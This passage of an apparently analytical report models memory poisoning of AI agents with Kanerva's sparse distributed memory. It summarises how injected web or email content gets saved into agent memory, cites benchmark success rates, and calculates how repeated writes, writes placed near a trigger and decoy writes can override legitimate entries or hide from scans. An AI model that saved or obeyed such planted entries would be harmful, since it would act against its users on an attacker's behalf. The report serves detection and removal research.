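# Kanerva's distributed memory as a model of memory poisoning in AI agents: can injected entries be found and removed?

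## Agent memory, memory poisoning and the argument from distributed storage

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses software tools to carry out tasks such as reading email, editing files and booking travel. The model works only on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time, and keeps none of it after the session ends. Developers therefore give agents a long-term memory, a store outside the model that holds facts, preferences and past experience for later sessions.

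In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save content the attacker has chosen in that store, and the content then influences the agent's later sessions. Anyone who suspects poisoning needs to know which entry was injected and whether it can be removed without also removing legitimate entries.

Pentti Kanerva, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed sparse distributed memory (SDM) in the 1980s as a mathematical model of human long-term memory. An SDM stores each item across hundreds of locations, and each location holds traces of several items. If the memories of AI agents resemble an SDM, a planted entry might be hard to find and even harder to remove.

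### What an agent does with its memory

An agent might handle correspondence for a small firm. On Monday the owner mentions that the firm bills its clients at the end of the month. After the session, the memory system adds a short note of this to a store of many others. Software may index the note, merge it with a similar one, or condense several notes into a summary (a derived record, or an entry produced from earlier ones). Three weeks later the owner tells the agent to send out the invoices. The memory system searches the store for relevant entries, finds the note and places it in the prompt, which the model then answers.

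Agent memory systems differ in how they store and retrieve entries. In some assistants the model saves entries by calling a memory tool, while in others a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Some systems retrieve the few entries closest in meaning to the request, and others put every stored entry into the prompt.

Suppose an outsider sent one of Monday's emails and made it look as if the owner wanted copies of outgoing invoices sent to an outside address. The example comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack. An agent without memory that followed the email might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the falsehood as the owner's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of the context window.

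That delay separates memory poisoning from ordinary prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document or web page misdirects the agent during the same session in which the agent reads it. A poisoned memory has to be written only once, whereas an injected prompt must be present each time it is to work. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that the infection is over before the harmful action begins, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time never examines both together.

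### Ways into the store

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sorted the ways that entries reach long-term memory into four write channels, by what triggers the write and what determines its wording. In the most direct channel, the material that the agent is reading contains an explicit instruction to save something, and the agent saves it as worded.

A less obvious route is a standing policy, which many developers give their agents, to save whatever seems relevant or important. Under such a policy, the email about invoices need not give an order, since a plausible remark about the firm's billing routine may be enough. Compaction is another route. When the context window fills up or the session closes, the model condenses the conversation into notes, and a statement that recurs across several documents tends to survive because the model takes repetition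 as a sign of importance. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, so if the invoice run included the extra address, the procedure will include it too.

The systems that Dash and colleagues examined typically have no check between deciding to write an entry and writing it. They also report that current systems do not reliably track provenance, the record of where an entry came from and what was made from it. Once stored, a false preference from a stranger's email looks the same as a true one from the owner.

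The later steps can increase the harm. At the storage step, as Lin and colleagues describe it, a system that distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson may give it higher priority in retrieval and make it seem more authoritative. At retrieval, the attack is more likely to succeed if the entry's wording closely matches that of likely requests. In the prompt, the entry appears as background knowledge about the user, with little to mark it as suspect. Agents that share a store can also pass the entry to one another.

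### How often it works

Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and ran them on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each case had two sessions. In the first, the agent encountered the hostile text during an ordinary task, and a language model judge then checked the memory store for the planted instruction or a paraphrase. In the second, the agent received a related request, and the judge checked whether the response reflected the planted instruction.

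On average, the poison reached the store in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. When it did, it influenced the second session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. The paper does not combine these rates, but multiplying them within each class of attack and averaging the results implies that the email led to misbehaviour in roughly 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

Much of the gap comes from how the two agents read and write memory. Hermes copies its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes also saves more readily, storing fabricated facts that carried no instruction to save them 65% of the time, compared with 8% for OpenClaw. All the tests used a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, and for email, chat and web tasks the hostile text came in a labelled block rather than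 through the agent's own tools. The figures are therefore better evidence about the two designs than about the risk in any particular product.

Filters built against prompt injection stop only some memory poisoning. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the attacks with telltale wording but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Some poisoned entries will therefore get through and have to be found later.

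*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack as a chain of three conditions: the system writes the false entry, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. In its tests, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the poisoned entry for 90–98% of requests on a related topic and 3–18% of requests on unrelated ones. The invoice entry would usually be retrieved when the owner asked about billing, but rarely when the owner asked about travel or meetings. The kind of query that retrieves a poisoned entry is called its trigger.

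Pulipaka and colleagues report that, over the whole chain and with related requests, attacks succeeded in 41–74% of cases when the aim was to influence a conversation and in 3–66% when it was to make the agent do something. The second range seems to be wide mostly because models differ in how often they store the planted entry. With its own memory tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 6.5% of the action cases, and GPT-5.4 in 97%. Both models date from the first half of 2026 and have since had successors.

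Such attempts also occur outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described a practice they named "AI Recommendation Poisoning" (Microsoft, 2026). Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, the researchers found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance.

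All of these companies were legitimate businesses, and some of the tools were freely available as marketing aids. The counts are of attempts, and it is not known how many assistants stored the message. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Still, the technique is established enough that MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry for it, called *Memory*.

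Microsoft advises users to open the assistant's settings, look through the saved memories and delete any that seem suspicious. This requires a list in which each memory is a separate item, and the memory in Kanerva's model has no such list.

### Kanerva's memory in miniature

An ordinary computer memory stores each item in one place, and a new item written there replaces the old one. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) describes a memory, the SDM, that stores each item in multiple places and adds it to what is already there. These places, called hard locations, each have a fixed random address and a row of counters that start at zero. Each item to be stored also comes with an address. The memory activates all the hard locations whose addresses are close enough to the item's address, and these form the item's activation set. In each of them, a counter goes up by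 one where the item has a 1 and down by one where it has a 0, so whatever was stored before remains part of the total.

An invented example with ten hard locations shows the effect. The memory holds three items, each coded as four bits and written to four locations: the false invoice preference (1100), the owner's home airport (1010) and the preferred hour for meetings (0011).

| Hard location | Items written there | Counters afterwards |
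|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | invoice | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | invoice, meeting | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | invoice, airport | +2, 0, 0, −2 |
| 5 | airport | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| 6 | airport | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| 7 | airport, meeting | 0, −2, +2, 0 |
| 8 | meeting | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 9 | meeting | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 10 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The memory stores only the counters, and the middle column is included to help the reader. To read the invoice item back, the memory activates locations 1 to 4 again and adds their counters position by position, which gives +4, +2, −2, −4. Positive totals become 1 and the others become 0, so the result is 1100, the item originally stored.

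If the invoice item were the only one in memory, the totals would have been +4, +4, −4, −4. The actual totals differ because of cross-talk, the contribution of other stored items to the read-out. Cross-talk arises because activation sets overlap. The invoice item shares location 3 with the meeting item and location 4 with the airport item. In Kanerva's words, a read-out returns all the copies of the target "plus a few copies of many other words that have been stored". Here the target's four copies outweigh the stray copies, and Kanerva calculated how long this remains true as the memory fills.

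An inspector who had only the counters would have a harder time. Location 3 has been written to twice, yet its counters are identical to those of location 10, which has never been written to. The counters at location 4 fit the invoice and airport items, but they would fit 1110 and 1000 equally well. Locations 1 and 2 show the invoice item alone only because the example memory is nearly empty. Kanerva's sample memory has a million hard locations and 10,000 items, each stored in about 445 locations, so a location holds between four and five items on average.

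### The argument

From this picture one can build an argument about poisoned agents. It has five premises:

1. The memory spreads each item over many storage places.
2. Different items share those places.
3. So nobody can localise an unknown item, that is, identify which storage places or which entry carry it.
4. So removing the item harms unrelated items.
5. The memories of AI agents work this way.

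Therefore nobody can cleanly remove a poisoned entry from an agent's memory.

The miniature memory lends some support to the first four. The invoice item is stored in four locations, two of which it shares with other items. Someone who knows neither its content nor its address has to guess from sums that different sets of writes could have produced. Resetting locations 1 to 4 to zero removes the invoice item, but it also removes one of the airport item's four copies and one of the meeting item's four copies. Collateral damage is the loss of recall of legitimate items caused by such a removal.

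The argument depends heavily on the "so" in premises 3 and 4. Items share storage places by design, but it is an inference that this sharing makes an item untraceable or its removal destructive. Whether that follows may depend on how full the memory is, what the investigator already knows and the method of removal. The two inferences are also separate, since an investigator might know exactly which item is bad and still be unable to remove it without harm.

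Premise 5 extends the argument from Kanerva's model to the systems under attack, and recent research makes that step look plausible at first. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on neuroscience to build *HeLa-Mem*, an agent memory in which entries that come up together become more strongly linked. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) is about interference between an agent's stored memories, for instance when a search returns several past experiences that reflect different states of affairs and relevance alone does not settle which one applies. Lin and colleagues add that a cluster of slightly biased memories may shift an agent's behaviour well before any one of them would trigger a safety filter, which seems to resemble a harmful item with no single location. But "association" and "interference" may not mean the same thing in these systems as in an SDM.

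The following sections test the premises, beginning with the arithmetic of cross-talk.

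## Cross-talk and capacity in sparse distributed memory

The first two premises hold for any SDM by design. The harm from sharing depends on how many locations two items have in common and how many items the memory holds. Kanerva's formulas cover both.

### The construction

An address in an SDM is a string of N bits. In Kanerva's sample memory, N is 1,000, so there are 2^1000 possible addresses, far too many to give each its own storage location. The memory instead has M = 1,000,000 storage locations, called hard locations, whose addresses are a sparse random sample of the possible ones.

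The Hamming distance between two addresses is the number of positions at which they differ. An address x activates every hard location within a Hamming distance H, which is 447 in the sample memory. Two random addresses differ in about 500 positions, give or take 16, so few locations fall within that radius. The probability p that a given location does is 0.000445, which gives the 445 or so locations per item.

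Two matrices describe the whole memory. Matrix A holds the fixed addresses of the hard locations, one per row. Matrix C holds the counters, with one row per location and one column for each bit of a word, the string of bits that makes up an item's content. With bits written as −1 and +1, the product Ax scores the similarity of x to each hard address. A threshold function y turns these scores into a 1 for each activated location and a 0 for every other. Writing the word w at the address x is then

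C := C + y(Ax) ⊗ w

where the outer product ⊗ adds w to every activated row and leaves the other rows unchanged. Reading sums the activated rows and thresholds the totals at zero, as in the miniature memory, except that −1 now stands for 0. Because writing is pure addition, the order of the writes makes no difference, and subtracting the same term would undo a write as long as no counter has reached its limit.

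### Signal and noise

When the memory reads at the target's address, every stored item adds its own bit, +1 or −1, to the sum at each bit position, once for each location it shares with the target. The overlap between two items' activation sets is therefore the weight that one has in the read-out of the other.

The target overlaps completely with itself, so it contributes a signal of pM votes, 445 in the sample memory, all for the right answer. A hard location belongs to the activation sets of two unrelated addresses with probability p², so two unrelated items share p²M locations on average, or 0.2 in the sample memory. With T = 10,000 items stored, these overlaps add up to about 2,000 stray votes, more than four times the target's own. The target's votes still determine the result because the stray votes are −1 as often as +1 and largely cancel out.

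The variance of the sum measures how far they fail to cancel. Kanerva treats the overlaps as independent Poisson variables (counts of rare events, whose variance equals their mean). Each unrelated item then adds p²M + (p²M)² to the variance. The target adds pM, because the size of an activation set itself varies a little from one address to another. Together they give

σ² ≈ pM + T[p²M + (p²M)²] = pM[1 + pT(1 + p²M)]

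and dividing the squared signal by this variance gives the square of the signal-to-noise ratio:

ρ² ≈ pM / [1 + pT(1 + p²M)]

For the sample memory, the variance of the sum is about 2,817, of which 445 comes from the target and 2,372 from cross-talk. The standard deviation is about 53, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 445/53, or about 8.4. A bit comes out wrong only if the sum falls at least 8.4 standard deviations below its mean, which under a normal distribution happens less than once in 10^16 reads. These are calculations from Kanerva's formulas, not published figures.

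The formulas are good approximations. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) checked this version of the variance by simulation and found it more accurate than the one in Kanerva's 1988 book. Keeler, in *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, compared a similar approximation with an exact calculation by Philip Chou. The approximation and the exact calculation can diverge when unrelated items share about one location on average. In the sample memory, unrelated items share about 0.2 locations on average.

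Items in a lightly loaded SDM can share storage without harming one another. On the same Poisson assumption, each item in the sample memory shares at least one location with about 1,800 others. It seldom shares more than one with any of them, and every item remains readable.

### How much the memory can hold

Turning the ratio upside down shows what limits recall:

1/ρ² ≈ 1/(pM) + T/M + p²T

The first term is large when each item has too few copies, and the last is large when activation sets are so big that unrelated items overlap heavily. Changing the radius can reduce one of these terms at the expense of increasing the other. The middle term is the load, which can't be reduced by changing the radius.

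Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best activation probability, p ≈ (2MT)^(−1/3). For the sample memory this is 0.000368, or 368 locations per item. Distances are whole numbers, so Kanerva had to choose between a radius of 446, which captures 354 locations, and one of 447, which captures 445. The choice matters little, since the ratio would be 8.43 at the exact optimum instead of 8.38.

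As M grows with T/M held fixed, the outer terms shrink towards zero and ρ² approaches M/T. Kanerva defines capacity as the largest load at which the memory returns each bit correctly with a chosen probability, the bit fidelity. A fidelity of 0.999 requires ρ = 3.09, so the limit for a very large memory is 1/3.09², or 0.105 items per hard location. For a million hard locations, Kanerva gives 0.096, or 96,000 items.

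That figure assumes the best p for the heavier load, about 0.000173, so that each item occupies only 173 locations. If the radius stays at 447, the memory reaches the same error rate at about 85,500 items. The table shows the sample memory as it fills at radius 447. All entries are calculated from Kanerva's formulas, assuming random data and exact addresses.

| Items stored | Items per hard location | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong bits in a 1,000-bit word |
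|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 8.4 | practically none |
| 50,000 | 22 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 96,000 | 43 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 | 89 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 500,000 | 222 | 1.3 | 99 |

In this calculation, recall worsens gradually as more items are stored. An average word comes back with one or two wrong bits at 96,000 items and about twenty at 192,000.

Inexact addresses lower the capacity considerably. A query rarely matches the exact address where an item was stored, and a read at a nearby address reaches only some of the item's copies. Jaeckel (1989), in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory*, calculated the effect for a million locations and a slightly larger radius of 451. If the read address differs from the storage address in 100 of its 1,000 bits, the memory can hold only about 6,400 items before more than 1% of the bits come out wrong. Kanerva advises storing no more items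 than 1–5% of the number of hard locations.

Capacity grows in proportion to the number of hard locations, a result that *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) also reached by a different route. An SDM can therefore store more patterns without making them longer, unlike a Hopfield network, an associative memory in which every unit connects to every other. A Hopfield network of n units stores patterns of n bits, and by the usual rule of thumb false memories appear once it holds about 0.14n of them. For the SDM, Keeler (1986), in *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models*, reports simulations in which false memories appeared at about 0.13 items per location. However, Keeler also found that the two designs store the same amount of information per counter or connection, so the SDM is no better at keeping items apart in a given amount of storage.

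Cross-talk can grow while recall stays correct. *TANSAR* (2026) studies correlation matrix memories, close relatives of the SDM that add items into one matrix without hard locations. In its tests, the memory still returned the right items when they outnumbered the dimensions, even though cross-talk kept growing as the theory predicted. Taking the sign of each sum hides the same growth in an SDM, so an item can lose much of its margin before any bit changes.

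### Overlap and distance

The average overlap of 0.2 applies to unrelated addresses, and similar addresses share far more locations. Jaeckel reprints the overlaps that Kanerva's book gives for a radius of 451, at which an address activates about 1,000 locations. The right-hand column below gives the corresponding values for the sample memory's radius of 447.

| Hamming distance between addresses | Shared locations, H = 451 (Kanerva) | Shared locations, H = 447 (calculated) |
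|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 445 |
| 50 | 445 | 183 |
| 100 | 267 | 104 |
| 200 | 97 | 33 |
| 300 | 30 | 9 |
| 400 | 7 | 2 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2 |

The calculation approximates the distances from a random hard location to two addresses as a pair of normal variables with correlation 1 − 2d/N, where d is the distance between the addresses. The expected overlap is M times the probability that both distances fall within the radius. For H = 451 the same method gives 264, 95 and 29 at distances of 100, 200 and 300, close to Kanerva's 267, 97 and 30.

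The overlap between two addresses falls steeply as they differ in more bits. Two addresses that differ in a tenth of their bits share nearly a quarter of their locations, about 500 times as many as two unrelated addresses share. If the coding places similar subjects at nearby addresses, a false entry about billing would interfere with true entries about billing but hardly at all with entries about the owner's home airport.

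### What an injected item does to its neighbours

Suppose an attacker writes an item at a distance of 100 from a legitimate one, in a sample memory that already holds 10,000 items. When the memory reads the legitimate item at its exact address, the injected item contributes 104 votes in each bit position. These votes strengthen the legitimate item where the two items agree and lower the sum from 445 to 341 where they disagree. Cross-talk from all the other items has a standard deviation of about 49, so even the lower sum is seven standard deviations above zero, and the memory still returns the legitimate item intact.

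Repetition changes this, because each additional write of the same item subtracts another 104. The next table shows the outcome in the disputed positions, again calculated from Kanerva's formulas, with both overlaps set to their average values.

| Times the injected item is written | Mean sum for the legitimate bit | Disputed bits that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | practically none |
| 2 | 237 | fewer than one in a million |
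| 3 | 133 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 29 | 28% |
| 5 | −75 | 94% |
| 6 | −179 | over 99.9% |

After five writes, a read at the legitimate address returns the attacker's value for almost all the bits where the attacker's word differs from the legitimate item. The change is abrupt, since a recall test after three writes would find only three in a thousand of those bits wrong.

The number of writes needed rises quickly with distance. An injected item at a distance of 50 needs three writes to push the mean sum below zero, one at 200 needs 14, and one at 300 needs 50. The last figure also holds only if the counters have unlimited range. With counters that stop at ±15, as in Kanerva's example, the nine shared locations can never outweigh the more than 400 others. About 82% of unrelated items share no location with the injected item, so no amount of repetition affects them.

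An attacker may be able to change what a query retrieves without outvoting the legitimate item at its own address. The figures above assume that the query matches that address exactly, but in ordinary use a query is only close to it. If the query is 50 bits from the injected address and 100 bits from the legitimate one, the injected item contributes 183 votes and the legitimate item 104. After a single write, the injected item then determines about 95% of the bits on which the two differ, although the legitimate item is undamaged and can still be retrieved from its own address. Placing an entry close to the expected trigger therefore takes fewer writes than destroying the entry it contradicts.

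Some experimental evidence supports the effect of repetition. In *Realizing Forgetting in a Modified Sparse Distributed Memory System*, Ramamurthy, D'Mello and Franklin (2006) stored sets of six related episodes in an SDM they had adapted for software agents. They wrote one episode in each set many times and the other five less often. When they gave the memory a cue for one of the five, it sometimes returned the more frequently written episode. Their system also shrank its counters over time to imitate forgetting, which weakened the five most, so the result does not isolate repetition as the cause.

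Mass writing, in which an attacker fills the memory with many unrelated items, raises T and with it the noise in every read-out. In the sample memory, this attack takes many items to do damage. Doubling the number of items from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers the ratio from 8.4 to 6.2, and errors are still too rare to matter. Reaching one wrong bit in a thousand takes about 75,500 extra items, and the added noise makes the attacker's own entries harder to read too.

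Crowding one neighbourhood takes far fewer items. An item's contribution to the noise depends on the square of its overlap, so one item at a distance of 200 adds nearly 5,000 times as much variance as an unrelated one. By this calculation, 16 different items with random content at that distance from a legitimate entry add as much noise to its read-out as those 75,500 unrelated items.

### When the data are not random

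Nearly all of these formulas assume that addresses and words are random strings of bits, but Kanerva notes that real data tend to occur in clusters, leaving large regions of the address space empty. In an SDM with random hard locations, many locations then go unused, while items accumulate in the others until their counters hold mostly noise. Legitimate items crowd one another just as the 16 injected ones did.

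*A new approach to Kanerva's sparse distributed memory*, by Hely, Willshaw and Hayes (1997), states that the original design stored random data well but was inefficient with non-random data. They proposed a version without a fixed writing radius. In *A New Training Algorithm for Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory*, Caraig (2012) describes a write in this version as sending out a signal that loses a percentage of its strength at every location it reaches.

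The clearest measurements come from text. In *Encoding and Retrieval Efficiency of Episodic Data*, D'Mello, Ramamurthy and Franklin (2005) stored short episodes of eight features, such as who did what to whom, where and when. Their simulated memories had 10,000 hard locations, and each write was meant to reach about 1% of them. They compared Kanerva's original design with a modified one that has a "don't care" symbol for missing features, averaging results over 100 randomly built memories.

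They counted a memory as full once it held about 96 episodes, or 1% of the number of hard locations. At that point, only 25.01% of the hard locations in the original design and 33.05% in the modified one had received any data. Ramamurthy and colleagues later cited the same figures as a source of unwanted interference. The right comparison is with about 62%, the share of locations that 96 random items would touch by chance if each reached 1% of them. The text episodes thus used somewhat less than half of the space that random data would have used in the original design, and somewhat more than half in the modified one.

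Recall was far worse than the use of space would suggest. For 96 random items read at their exact addresses, Kanerva's formula gives these memories a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.9, which means almost perfect recall. In the experiments of D'Mello and colleagues, the original design scored zero whenever the memory was more than half full. This happened even though their scoring allowed up to two wrong characters in a feature and gave partial credit for episodes with one or two lost features.

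Clustering was one of several causes. Many of the episodes and cues were missing features, which the original design treats as random noise. The text encoding was also fragile, since one wrong bit can turn a letter into a different character. Even so, a capacity derived for random strings is a poor guide to how many related pieces of text an SDM can hold.

*TANSAR* gives a formula for how similarity between addresses limits the capacity of correlation matrix memories. If the stored values are random, a memory can hold 1 + ε²/μ² items within a cross-talk tolerance of ε, where μ measures the typical similarity between addresses. Doubling μ therefore cuts the number of items to roughly a quarter.

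A designer can recover much of the lost capacity by fitting the memory to the data. Keeler proposed drawing the addresses of the hard locations from the same distribution as the data and adjusting the radius at each operation to keep the number of activated locations constant. The formulas for random data then apply again if the distribution is reasonably smooth and not too dense. Kanerva cites an experiment by Douglas Danforth in which recognition of spoken digits improved dramatically when addresses taken from spoken words replaced the random ones. This spreads the load over the whole memory, but two nearly identical addresses still activate mostly the same locations, so a false billing preference stored next to the true one would still interfere with it.

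## Finding an unknown entry in a distributed memory

Premise 3 is that nobody can locate an unknown item once a memory has spread it over shared places. But an item can be unknown in several ways. An investigator may know the address the attacker wrote to, the content of the entry, or neither. They may also have access to the counters, or only to the memory's outputs.

The numbers below are for Kanerva's sample memory with 10,000 items stored and a radius of 447, unless another load or radius is given. Those without a cited source were calculated for this report from Kanerva's formulas. The calculations assume that addresses and words are random and that counters never reach their limits.

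### The address is known

If a write log gives the address of a suspect entry, the investigator can compare it with the million hard addresses and mark those within 447 bits of it. These roughly 445 locations are the entry's activation set, and no other location holds any part of the entry. The set can be identified exactly however full the memory is, because it depends only on the fixed addresses. Reading at the address also recovers the stored word, as long as the memory is not over capacity.

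A roughly correct address is nearly as useful as the exact one. If it is wrong in 100 bits, it reaches 104 of the item's locations, and the read-out has about 18 wrong bits. This read-out is close enough to the true word for a search by content to find the remaining locations.

An attacker can corrupt the read-out without making the list of locations incorrect. If a false item and a legitimate one are each written once at the same address, their votes cancel wherever the two disagree, and the read-out is noise in those positions.

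### The content is known

An investigator who has caught the agent copying invoices to an outside address may be able to reconstruct the false preference without knowing where the memory put it. The test is to correlate the suspect word w with the counters C of every hard location m:

r(m) = (1/1000) × Σ C(m,u) w(u)

where the sum runs over the 1,000 bit positions u and the bits of w are −1 or +1. At a location that holds the word, the word contributes exactly 1 to this average. The other four or five words there contribute about 0, with a standard deviation of √(4.45/1000), or about 0.07. Everywhere else the average is about 0 with the same spread. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly. The expected number of false hits in the whole memory is about 0.02.

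The investigator can also recover the entry's address from the matching locations. A location in the activation set differs from the entry's address in about 443 bits on average, compared with 500 for a random location, so each of its address bits matches the entry's with a probability of about 56%. A majority vote on each bit across all 445 hard addresses recovers all but about 8 of the 1,000 bits. The investigator then knows roughly which queries retrieve the entry (its trigger).

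The search becomes less accurate as the memory fills. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed a similar test for items added together in a single vector. They note that when an item may be absent, the test needs a threshold, which trades false hits against misses. With 96,000 items in the memory, the standard deviation of r(m) is about 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 gives roughly 8,000 false hits along with the 445 true ones. Raising the threshold to 1 loses half of the true locations but leaves only about two false ones. The address estimated from the remaining locations has about 5% of its bits wrong, far fewer than expected by chance.

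Investigators will seldom have the exact wording of the entry. A guess that is wrong in a quarter of its bits still gives an average of 0.5 at the right locations. With a cut-off of 0.3, the search finds nearly all of these locations, plus about 90 wrong ones. Whether a paraphrase comes that close depends on how the system turns text into bits. If the system gives similar sentences unrelated bit strings, searching with a paraphrase finds nothing.

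Correlated text causes a different problem. If any two stored words agree in 55% of their bits instead of 50%, every crowded location correlates somewhat with the suspect word. At 10,000 items, the search then returns about 20,000 false hits, even with the cut-off adjusted for the higher average. Subtracting the pattern that the words have in common would remove much of this problem. Work by Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018) also suggests that correlation need not prevent decoding. In *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, they added up vectors that represent meanings, which are not random, and in many cases recovered the exact components with the help of a dictionary.

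An attacker might instead copy a legitimate entry and change only a detail, such as the address for invoices. If the two entries differ in 50 bits, a search for one also finds the locations of the other. Correlating over only those 50 bits separates them, because the average is +1 for the false entry and −1 for the true one, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

### Only the counters are available

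Without an address or a suspect word, an investigator has only the memory's million rows of counters to examine. In the miniature memory, an investigator could learn little from the counters because different sets of writes could leave the same values. With 1,000 bits per item instead of four, this almost never happens.

A location that holds a single word has every counter at +1 or −1, and the signs give the word. Two words can't produce this pattern, because two words leave every counter even. Three random words could produce it only if all three agreed in none of the 1,000 positions, which has a probability of about 10^−125.

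The probability that none of the other 9,999 items is stored in a given location is e^−4.45, or 1.2%. Each item is therefore expected to be the only one stored in about five of its 445 locations (445 × e^−4.45). Roughly 99.4% of items have at least one such location, so a single scan of the memory lists all but about 55 of the 10,000 items without any prior knowledge of them.

*Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (Goodrich and Mitzenmacher, 2011) describes a data structure built on the same idea. The table stores pairs of keys and values. Hash functions, which turn a key into effectively random positions, assign each pair to several cells. Each cell holds a count of its pairs, the sum of their keys and the sum of their values. A procedure called peeling lists the table's contents. It finds a cell with a count of one, reads off the pair and subtracts it from every cell it was assigned to. This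 may leave another pair alone in a cell, so the procedure repeats until no cell has a count of one.

An SDM has no count field, but if the stored words are random, an investigator can estimate how many a location holds from its counters. The counters are all odd or all even, depending on the number of words, and their average square is close to that number. The investigator can therefore peel an SDM too. After reading a word from a location that holds no other, the investigator finds the word's other locations by correlation and subtracts the word from them in a copy of the memory. Once the first 9,945 items are gone, the other 55 are easy to read.

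Goodrich and Mitzenmacher show that peeling almost always succeeds when there are more than c times as many cells as entries, and almost always fails when there are fewer. The factor c depends on how many cells each entry occupies. It is close to 1 for the small numbers they consider, but their formula gives about 48 when each entry occupies 445 cells. By this calculation, the sample memory can hold about 20,800 entries, an average of about nine per location, before peeling fails.

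| Items stored | Items per location | Locations an item has to itself | Items listed in one scan | Outcome of peeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 99.4% | complete |
| 15,000 | 6.7 | 0.56 | 43% | complete |
| 20,000 | 8.9 | 0.06 | 6% | complete |
| 25,000 | 11 | 0.007 | 0.7% | stalls |
| 96,000 | 43 | about 10^−16 | none | cannot start |

A smaller radius hardly helps at full load. With the best activation probability for 96,000 items, each item is stored in 173 locations, and the expected number of those that hold no other item is about 0.00001.

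As a Bloom table fills, looking up one key becomes unreliable while listing still works, because a lookup requires a cell that holds only that key. *Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables with Less Memory and Randomness* (2023) notes that peeling succeeds far more often than a simple lookup when each key has at least three cells. An SDM loses these abilities in the opposite order. A read pools hundreds of noisy copies and does not need a clean one, so single reads remain good up to 96,000 items, more than four times the limit for peeling. Designers can also tune a Bloom table for listing. In *Irregular Invertible Bloom Look-Up Tables*, Lázaro and Matuz (2021) analysed tables in which entries may occupy different numbers of cells, and their design recovered more entries than the best existing tables of the same size.

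Listing may still be possible when the peeling process stalls. The products of two locations' counters average 1 if the locations share an item and 0 if they share nothing. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation of that average is about 0.14, so comparing pairs of locations would also show which ones share an item. With 96,000 items, it is about 1.35, so a single pair is weak evidence, but nearly 100,000 pairs share each item.

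The same limit appears in hyperdimensional computing, which calculates with very long vectors and adds several of them into one. A hard location is a small sum of this kind. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, suggests that a system can readily decode the items in one vector only if there are fewer than ten. A hard location in the sample memory holds four or five items, or 43 at full load.

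*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ways of taking such sums apart. The simplest compares the sum with every entry in a codebook, a list of the possible components. Others subtract each decoded component to remove its cross-talk, much as peeling does. Combining subtraction with methods from signal processing raised the best reported yield for larger codebooks from 0.60 to 1.26 bits per dimension. Subtracting a wrong guess adds noise, so one variant starts with the component decoded with the most confidence.

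These methods need the codebook. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) likewise states that taking a combined vector apart requires the original seed vectors and the operations that combined them. An investigator of an unknown SDM has no codebook and can't try all 2^1000 possible words. In a lightly loaded memory, however, the investigator can build the codebook one word at a time from the locations that hold a single word.

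A trusted copy of the legitimate items would help even more. Goodrich and Mitzenmacher describe how two parties can compare databases by subtracting one party's entries from a table of the other's, which leaves only the differences. An investigator with a complete log of legitimate writes could subtract them from a copy of the counters in the same way. If an attacker had added 20 items to a full memory, those 20 would remain, each alone in nearly all of its locations. Only the unexplained items would then count toward the load for peeling. However, the subtraction has to be exact, and if the counters stop at ±15, about 3% of them would have lost at least one count by the time the memory held 96,000 items.

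Real text makes listing harder because its addresses cluster, so more items share each location. In experiments by D'Mello and colleagues, text reached roughly a third of the memory's locations. If the 10,000 items fell evenly on a third of the sample memory, each location in use would hold 13 of them, and peeling would stall.

An attacker who expects a scan can also hide a false item by never storing it alone. For example, the attacker could write the false item twice and a random decoy once, all at the same address. Reading there returns the false item by two votes to one, but none of its locations shows the pattern of a single word. In locations that hold nothing else, the counters are ±3 in about half the positions and ±1 in the others. Three unrelated words would give ±3 in only a quarter of them, so an inspector who knew of the trick could still recognise it. Goodrich and Mitzenmacher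 discuss a similar failure in their tables, where two different values under one key make all of that key's cells useless for listing. They call such cells "poisoned".

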